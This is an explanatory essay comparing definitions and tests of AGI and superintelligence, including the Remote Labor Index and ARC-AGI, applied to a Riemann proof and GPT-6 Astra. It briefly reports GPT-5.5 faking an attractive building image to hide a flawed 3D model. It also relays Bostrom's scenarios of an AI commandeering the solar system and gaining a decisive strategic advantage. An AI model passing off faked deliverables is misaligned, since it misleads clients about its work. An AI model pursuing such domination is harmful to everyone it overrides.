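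Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. One advantage is that this definition doesn't have to specify a date or a number of experts. They reject it because it invites the mistaken conclusion that people would no longer matter. Even if people could add nothing to the thinking, they would still have to use the system to produce things they found worthwhile. This is a better argument against the name than against the definition. They also mention a stronger objection, which is that the bar could be much higher. A system that outperformed every research field on Earth would not count as an ASI if it still benefited from working with people.

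Nobody can carry out either comparison in full. Genewein and colleagues say that tests against such groups would take far too long and need too many people, and that if we had an ASI, we would certainly not recognise it from its work on mundane tasks. Researchers can show that a program is superhuman at chess, but they have no practical test of general ability above the human level.

### Trying the definition on cases

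A pocket calculator is not a superintelligence, because it exceeds people at only one thing. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for any system that greatly exceeds people in one or a few domains, from calculators to programs that predict how proteins fold. In its example of 20 domains, an imaginary superintelligence exceeds people in 17 and a savant exceeds them in two, but the paper doesn't set a boundary between the two. A calculator also fails Genewein and colleagues' test, even at arithmetic, because experts in 2010 had calculators too.

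The rule about 2010 technology prevents the hypothetical group from building an ASI, but it doesn't settle which lesser tools the group may build. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo is clearly too narrow to be an ASI, but in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its designers relied on research and chips from after 2010, but the group would have until 2020 to make similar progress. If the group may build its own tools, it could probably produce something like AlphaGo, and an ASI would have to beat that program at Go. Otherwise, an ASI would only have to beat human players and the Go programs of 2010.

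The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is a harder case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and several independent checkers confirmed it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) notes that Bostrom used the same problem in a thought experiment in which an AI agent turns the solar system into computing hardware to solve it.

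Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but tens of thousands of them never spent ten years on it in a coordinated effort, so their failure doesn't show that AI outperformed the whole field. One mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has also drafted a proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it still has problems. If he can complete it, one person could have proved the hypothesis, and AI's advantage would be its much greater speed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports that the timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks.

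How much of the work to credit to Claude is also unclear. Alpöge proposed combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and found the corresponding situation in the full problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that Alpöge is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", meaning discoveries that neither people nor machines could have made alone. If that description fits this proof, Claude would fail the human-obsolescence test even on the problem it helped to solve.

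The verdict also depends on what the task was. Alpöge and Claude have established that the hypothesis is true but have not yet explained why, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* cites the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, who said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer it at all. A group of human experts would probably have understood much more of its own proof.

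Genewein and colleagues suggest that an ASI may need what the philosopher Margaret Boden called transformative creativity, the ability to create new ways of thinking, such as relativity and quantum theory. They argue that AI's achievements so far, including new theorems, mostly explore ways of thinking that people had already created. The Riemann proof might be an exception. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Mathematicians have not yet worked through enough of the proof to judge how new its ideas are.

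Even a wholly original proof would not make Claude an ASI, because it would be a success in only one field. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, expects the methods to generalise to any task with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Both could be right, because no program can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a proof.

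A million copies of a human-level system might not count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's 1998 definition, which excluded companies because they are not intellects. His later definition of collective superintelligence would include them if together they vastly outperformed every existing system. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to ASI. They cite a rough estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the number of running AI instances could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, one copy would become a million in a little over four years.

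Working at human speed, a million copies would supply a million person-years of labour each year, more than three times the total for the group of 30,000 experts. But a large amount of ordinary work doesn't necessarily add up to expert work. A million people who cannot follow a proof may be unable to write it together. The copies would have some advantages over a million people, because engineers could train one as a specialist and then duplicate it, and the copies could exchange information much faster. But human groups also benefit from their members' differences, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how far near-identical copies could do the same. Whether the million copies meet their definition therefore depends on which kinds of problem such a group can solve, which is not yet known.

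The last case is a system that matches experts in every field but exceeds them in none. It doesn't meet Bostrom's 1998 definition. Whether it meets the 2014 wording depends on which humans it must exceed, since it outperforms most people in every field but not the experts. Yudkowsky would exclude it, because in *Superintelligent* (2016) he requires a system to either outperform all humans by a significant margin or perform as well as possible in every cognitive domain. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence between their AGI and their ASI, but they don't name it.

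This case may not be entirely consistent. No person is an expert in everything, so the system would probably be superhuman at problems that require deep knowledge of several fields. It could also become an ASI without getting any cleverer. If 30,000 copies ran at ten times human speed and worked together as well as people do, they could do in one year what the group of experts does in ten. Any advantage in coordination would then put them ahead of the group.

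### One scale for AGI, ASI and AIXI

Genewein and colleagues base their single scale, with AIXI at the far end, on the Legg-Hutter measure. Because the measure is incomputable, nobody can work out where a real system falls on the scale. It also isn't centred on people, so a system could outscore us by doing well in environments that nobody cares about.

AIXI is also a learning algorithm rather than a trained model, so Genewein and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would be with a network's design and training method together. Comparing it with a trained model requires first giving AIXI the same training data. Without any data, AIXI would have less information about prime numbers than Claude does. Even with the same data, AIXI is guaranteed to outperform a specialised model only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

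Real systems perform far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, so any single score depends on the weight given to each task. Here is an invented example with scores from 0 to 1.

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Planning a wedding | Average | Average if weddings count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagged | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Even | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
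| Superhuman | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The jagged system ranks above the even one when all three tasks count equally, but below it when weddings count double. Genewein and colleagues accept that systems with similar scores may have very different abilities. They also leave open whether jaggedness is a basic property of AI or only a result of measuring AI against people.

They reply that they don't use the measure literally. They want to discuss how AI might get from AGI to ASI, which requires only a rough description of each and a large difference between them. If the range of tasks seems too broad, one could give more weight to tasks of human interest. This reply works for AGI and ASI because of how they define the two. The superhuman system in the table beats the other two at every task, so it comes first whatever the weights. An ASI would likewise be better than an AGI at virtually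 everything, so only an extreme choice of weights could reverse their order. But the reply doesn't help to rank two real systems when each is better at some tasks, which is usual near the threshold of AGI.

A continuous scale of intelligence does not show that any particular system can keep moving up it. The Legg-Hutter score rises smoothly with compute only if the algorithms are ideal. Practical systems learn efficiently because their designs include assumptions about the world, but these assumptions can limit how capable the systems become, however much compute they get. Genewein and colleagues still think it implausible that progress would stop exactly at the human level. They expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or progress fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI.

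### Superhuman but not all-powerful

A superintelligence could outperform people at a task and still have limits. Yudkowsky's example is noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence can play perfectly but can't beat a person who also makes no mistakes. Genewein and colleagues also point to the halting problem, the physical limits on computation, and the time, energy and materials needed to build things.

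Thinking faster doesn't speed up the rest of the world. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, a mind running a million times as fast as ours must wait five million years by its own clock. A simulation could shorten the wait only if it were accurate enough, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that living organisms, economies or the weather can always be simulated that accurately.

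An ASI could also lack information that reasoning can't supply. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by about 20 days, and another 20 days would require measurements a thousand times more precise again.

These limits are a poor guide to what an ASI could do in practice. It couldn't play provably perfect chess, but existing programs beat every human player without doing so. Ruling out a useful ability would require showing that even a good approximation is out of reach. Theorists understand the limits of approximation much less well, according to Genewein and colleagues, who therefore don't claim to know whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the climate.

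Bostrom's fear of superintelligence doesn't depend on unlimited power either. According to *Don't Fear the Reaper*, he argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough for world domination. The system would only need to be far enough ahead of its rivals, which face the same laws of physics. But superintelligence is defined by cognitive performance, so the definition doesn't establish that a system would gain this advantage. A system that could outthink a whole research field might still have no money, factories or access to the outside world.

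## The main definitions of AGI and how each is measured

Comparing a system with individual people should be feasible, whereas nobody can test one against a whole research field. The tester still has to choose the people, the tasks and the standard of success, and the best-known definitions of AGI differ on these choices. OpenAI's charter refers to paid work. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" ranks a system among skilled adults. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the tests that psychologists give to people, and François Chollet asks how efficiently a system learns. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that such definitions measure different quantities, so the same system can qualify as AGI under one and fail to qualify under another.

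### Paid work: OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't explain any of these terms. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeated its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, again without saying how to recognise AGI.

"Most" could be measured by number of workers or by wages. Suppose an economy has 60 care workers who earn $20,000 a year each and 40 engineers who earn $50,000 each. A system that outperforms only the engineers covers 40% of the workers but 62.5% of the wages ($2 million of $3.2 million), so it meets the definition only if "most" is measured by wages. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd reads the charter more strictly, as requiring that people would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job.

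The phrase "economically valuable" ties the definition to prices, but some work that takes intelligence, such as raising one's own children, pays nothing. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) add in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no definite economic value, though they can earn money indirectly through books or good management. Automation also changes prices. Once a program translates letters for almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller share of valuable work, and people move to jobs that programs do worse. A system could therefore take over one occupation after another without ever doing "most" economically valuable work. Fixing the list of jobs avoids this problem, and Genewein and colleagues took a similar approach to superintelligence by fixing the technology at its 2010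 level. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold of this kind for AGI, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

Plumbing and nursing are valuable work too, so OpenAI's charter seems to require AGI to have a body. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Older ideas of AGI did include physical skill. In 1970, according to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that common definitions dropped physical skill when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

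"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that drafts a contract on request and leaves a lawyer to check it, however good the draft. The charter's definition starts with those two words, so Aguilera Briones's criticism that it leaves its position on autonomy unstated seems misplaced. But the definition doesn't say how autonomous a system must be, such as how long it must work without help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, drops the autonomy requirement. Its definition covers systems "capable of performing most economically valuable work at or above human level", so a system only has to equal people.

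The Remote Labor Index tests AI directly on paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects supplied by 358 freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

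*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to Fable 5, but its rate would have been 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22. AI judges could not replace the human evaluators, because they put GPT-5.5's success rate at almost three times what the humans found. On one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, but its actual 3D model was flawed. An evaluator can find such flaws only by opening the 3D model in the right software.

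Even 16% is far from "most", but these projects are not a fair sample of the economy. Leaving out physical labour and direct contact with clients probably raises the rate. The index also contains many projects that require professional graphics software, which AI agents operate badly, so ordinary office work may suit them better. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the points in a grading scheme, which does not necessarily mean they finished 65% of the tasks to a professional standard. A floor plan with a third of its details wrong might earn 67% under this scheme but would fail on the Remote Labor Index.

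Morris and colleagues' main objection is that an economic definition seems to require deployment. A system might be able to do most jobs but do none of them because the law forbids it or customers prefer people. Employment figures would then reflect regulation and taste as well as ability. RAND's definition avoids this by counting what a system is "capable of" doing. That is right in principle, but Aguilera Briones points out that it is hard to establish what a system could feasibly do without deploying it. The Remote Labor Index does this for work that a client can judge from the finished files, which excludes the work of a nurse or a head teacher.

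### Rank among skilled adults: "Levels of AGI"

Morris and colleagues, who were at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine definitions, including the charter's, before proposing their own. They concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works, and should not require the system to be deployed. It should cover cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but need not cover physical ones. They also wanted a series of levels instead of a single threshold, like the levels used for self-driving cars. Their grid combines five levels of AI performance, plus a level for no AI, with two degrees of generality.

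| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Does not apply | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks for a program |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
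| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall. Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI", and that the definition in OpenAI's charter was nearer to Exceptional AGI.

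The percentiles are relative only to adults who have the relevant skill, which for writing in English means adults who are literate and fluent in the language. Very few people can interpret a chest X-ray, so a system that equalled the median radiologist would outperform almost everybody but rate only as Competent. Genewein and colleagues require AGI to match the median person, which is a much lower standard for any specialised skill.

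Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from work without AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully independent agent. Better abilities make the higher levels possible, but a designer can choose a lower one. A system that only answered questions could therefore be an AGI under their definition, but probably not under OpenAI's, which requires high autonomy.

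The grid does not come with a list of tasks for testing systems. Morris and colleagues also don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 85 tasks out of 100 would be Competent if the required share were 80%, but only Emerging if it were 90%. According to Scientific American, the paper also gives no way to establish the human skill levels. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied the tasks are.

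Morris and colleagues give no list of tasks because, they argue, nobody can enumerate everything a general intelligence could do. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. To show that a system has not reached a level, testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system that passes most of the benchmark, including the new tasks, has reached the level for practical purposes. Adding tasks is sensible because developers would otherwise train for the test. But a system could pass most of the tasks and still fail some that people find easy, and the grid alone doesn't determine which rule applies in that case.

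In March 2026 another DeepMind team, which again included Morris and Legg, set out a way of measuring. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
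- executive functions, such as planning

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Evaluators first give the system a range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, a broader group than the skilled adults used for comparison in 2023. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

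Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is harder than matching a typical person, who is usually weak at something. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would manage it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher. It would be one in 11 if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution.

Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, because that is what people use. But tools can invalidate a test. For example, a question about historical events no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. At a minimum, Burnell and colleagues would give the human participants the same tools.

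The paper profiles hypothetical systems because good tests do not yet exist for every faculty. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five of the ten faculties where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Psychological tests: "A Definition of AGI"

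Five months earlier, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a framework that produces a single number. The paper defines AGI as a system able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities. The theory is based mainly on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Psychologists have applied factor analysis to test results for about a century, and most major intelligence tests now follow the theory to some extent.

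Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities from the theory and give each one 10% of the total score. A system that scores 100% is an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
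| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each broad ability divides into narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning is worth 10 points, with 2 for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. Theory of mind means working out what other people know. One question describes a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and asks whether Mary, who takes it to the till, is likely to know about the mould. Adaptation means working out an unstated rule for sorting cards when told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, with half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

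The model scored zero for long-term memory storage on tasks such as recalling the ending of a novel draft that the user had shown it the day before. Developers partly work around this weakness by giving models working memories large enough to hold whole codebases. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" because they make a system look more general than it is. They expect large working memories to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also warn that the total score can hide such a weakness, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

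In August 2026, the official website for the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, writing before GPT-6, expected GPT-5.4 to do better with a suitable harness, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. The definition describes tasks and doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders may give it different scores.

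A full score also requires more than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree alone would not be enough. The sample questions cover calculus, the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. A blind professor would lose points for visual processing despite clearly having general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues list this framework among those that lack robust comparisons with human performance.

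A deeper problem is that factor analysis finds abilities by looking at differences between people. An ability that all healthy adults had to the same degree would therefore produce no factor, even if machines lacked it completely. A machine may also have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. People who can repeat a long list of numbers backwards tend to reason well too, so a psychologist can treat one ability as evidence of the other, but a few lines of code can reverse a million numbers and do nothing else. Morris and colleagues had warned that researchers must check whether psychological tests suit computers before relying on them. Mitchell likewise told Scientific American that a machine with a certain score on a human test can't necessarily do what a person with that score can. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, doubts such tests even for people, and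 sees them as snapshots of current cultural values.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they test the narrow abilities directly and don't infer one from another. They use the theory mainly as a checklist, and with it they found an important weakness in GPT-5, which did not remember yesterday's conversation as almost any adult would. They also cite studies in which many AI models' capabilities rose together with training compute. This suggests that models, like people, differ along some common dimension. It doesn't show that the ten human abilities are the right divisions for machines, because more compute could improve many unrelated skills at once.

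The theory is therefore more convincing for finding gaps than for proving that none remain. A low score on memory or reasoning shows a real limitation, whatever the theory's origins. A score of 100% would be weaker evidence that a machine has no gaps, because it might lack something so universal among people that psychologists never needed to test for it. Todd also guesses that 100% wouldn't be sufficient for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to benchmark.

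### Efficient learning: Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests

All the measures so far score what a system can already do, even if learning is one of the tasks. Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. For example, two programs might become equally good at a new card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after two million. If their designers built in the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this definition. But if the first program's designer had written the winning strategy into it, its quick success would be little evidence of intelligence.

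Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) to compare finite systems, which Wang's definition provides no way to do. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some unstated change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles rely on ideas nearly everyone has, such as objects and counting, to keep differences in prior knowledge small. The private puzzles are new to the solver, so memorised answers don't help.

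ARC Prize (2024), which runs a yearly competition on the test, reported that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. The grand prize required 85%, and no one won it. A second leaderboard allowed large language models and about 1,000 times as much compute, yet its scores rose at a similar pace.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the puzzles harder for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training could solve all the tasks, while the best of 1,455 competing teams reached 24%, using $0.20 of compute per task. The cost limits how far a team can replace insight with brute-force search. Cost efficiency is different from Chollet's kind of efficiency, which concerns how much knowledge and experience a system needs to do something new.

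ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the puzzles with games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games with 183 levels in total, 55 games that only the organisers use for evaluations, and another 55 for the competition.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number that people needed when they first played. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is

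level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline, the number of actions taken by the better human players, and a is the number the system takes. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. A system that uses fewer actions than the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, and later levels count for more. Because the ratio is squared, a system that finished every level of every game with twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25% overall. A low score can therefore mean that the system solved the games but learned slowly.

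Some of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 may come from its pictures rather than from learning. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games, presents five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being told the rules, and people did not show the efficiency advantage they have on the original games. This is good evidence, though from only five games, that a model can discover rules in text that it fails to find on a grid. ARC-AGI-3's defenders could reply that some of its puzzles are spatial by nature, which the *DiG-bench* paper concedes, so the text versions may be easier. They could also say that an AGI should understand what it sees, but then the test would partly measure vision, and a low score would no longer show how efficiently a system learns.

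The score also differs from Chollet's definition because it counts only actions during the game, while the definition accounts for everything the player knew beforehand. A model trained on thousands of similar games has an advantage over one that wasn't, even if the test games are secret. Human players bring a lifetime of experience and inherited abilities, which we have no common unit for comparing with a training run. The tests are best seen as a practical approximation to the definition, and they cover a small part of what people learn. Hendrycks and colleagues place this kind of abstract reasoning within on-the-spot reasoning, one of their ten abilities, so even a perfect result on the tests could add at most 10 percentage points to their score.

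### What each definition requires

The table compares the four definitions, with DeepMind's 2026 framework in a separate row. "Learning after deployment" means picking up new knowledge or skills while in use, after the developer has finished training the system.

| Definition | Physical ability | Autonomy | Learning after deployment | Efficiency | Human comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
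| OpenAI's charter | Unclear, since much valuable work is physical | Required, to an unstated degree | Not mentioned, though many jobs need it | Not mentioned | "Humans", with no further detail |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Not required | Not required; has its own scale | Required, as the ability to learn new skills | Not required | The median adult who has the relevant skill |
| Burnell and colleagues | Motor control is among the abilities listed | Not required, but planning is | One of the ten faculties | Response speed, measured separately | Representative adults with at least an upper secondary education |
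| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not required | Not required | Required, as long-term memory storage | Speed at simple tasks | A highly proficient, well-educated adult |
| Chollet, as tested by ARC-AGI-3 | Not required | The system must discover the goal itself | Required, within each game | Central: actions needed to learn and finish | People playing each game for the first time |

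## One system under several definitions: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, which gave people a real system to argue about. Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test on which Astra had its most striking result, was more careful. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a major milestone but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

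### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He and his colleagues had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment that everyone would recognise. He didn't apply the definition in OpenAI's charter to Astra.

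Huang wrote in his post that training used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, but he did not define AGI. He had used at least two definitions before. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, in answer to a question about an AI that could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). According to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Huang and Nvidia have also defined AGI as a system that gets top scores in professional certifications and standardised tests across many fields. A system could easily pass the exam test and fail the company test, since plenty of people with excellent exam results could not build a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the September post didn't mention the company test. She also reports that the AI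 critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly had one, but that doesn't make his claim false.

### What the tests asked

The table compares Astra's main results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. ARC Prize measured Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores. Most of the other results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort.

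| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness that preserves reasoning | The same | About 30% (OpenAI's estimate) | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate ordinary software, with partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% |
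| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out professional tasks on a computer | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Complete business workflows with many steps in several applications | 18.1% | 41.4% |

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize set this baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

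Astra is less efficient with money. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered the 55 games that ARC Prize keeps for evaluations. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Other tests showed much less progress. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did worse than Sol on the firm's test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Live Science says these findings contradict OpenAI's results, but OpenAI's table includes the unchanged index score, and a model can improve greatly at unfamiliar games and mathematics without improving at office work.

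OpenAI also changed five of the published figures after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It lowered Astra's reported hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented content, from 4.2% to 2% and later changed it back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Variation of that size makes small differences less meaningful, but it hardly affects the jump on ARC-AGI-3.

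Other models soon caught up on that test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. The list doesn't name the harness, but its score for GPT-6 is 99.95%, so the later scores probably come from similar set-ups. If a score near 100% were enough for AGI, three companies would have built it by mid-November.

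### The model or the model with its harness

Both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same trained model. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features for preserving its models' hidden reasoning between requests and compressing long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in this harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

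A comparison with Sol suggests that both the model and the harness contributed to Astra's 99.9%, although The Next Web credits the harness alone. The Hacker News user intenex quotes OpenAI's estimate that Sol would score about 30% with the harness that Astra used. Replacing Sol with Astra therefore adds about 70 points in that harness and 55 in the standard one. Switching from the standard harness to Astra's adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. But a good harness can make up for a weaker model. Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

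Which of the two scores should count depends on what people are judging. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which also lets ARC Prize compare different companies' models on equal terms. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system's memory is in the trained network or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the whole system can learn and adapt.

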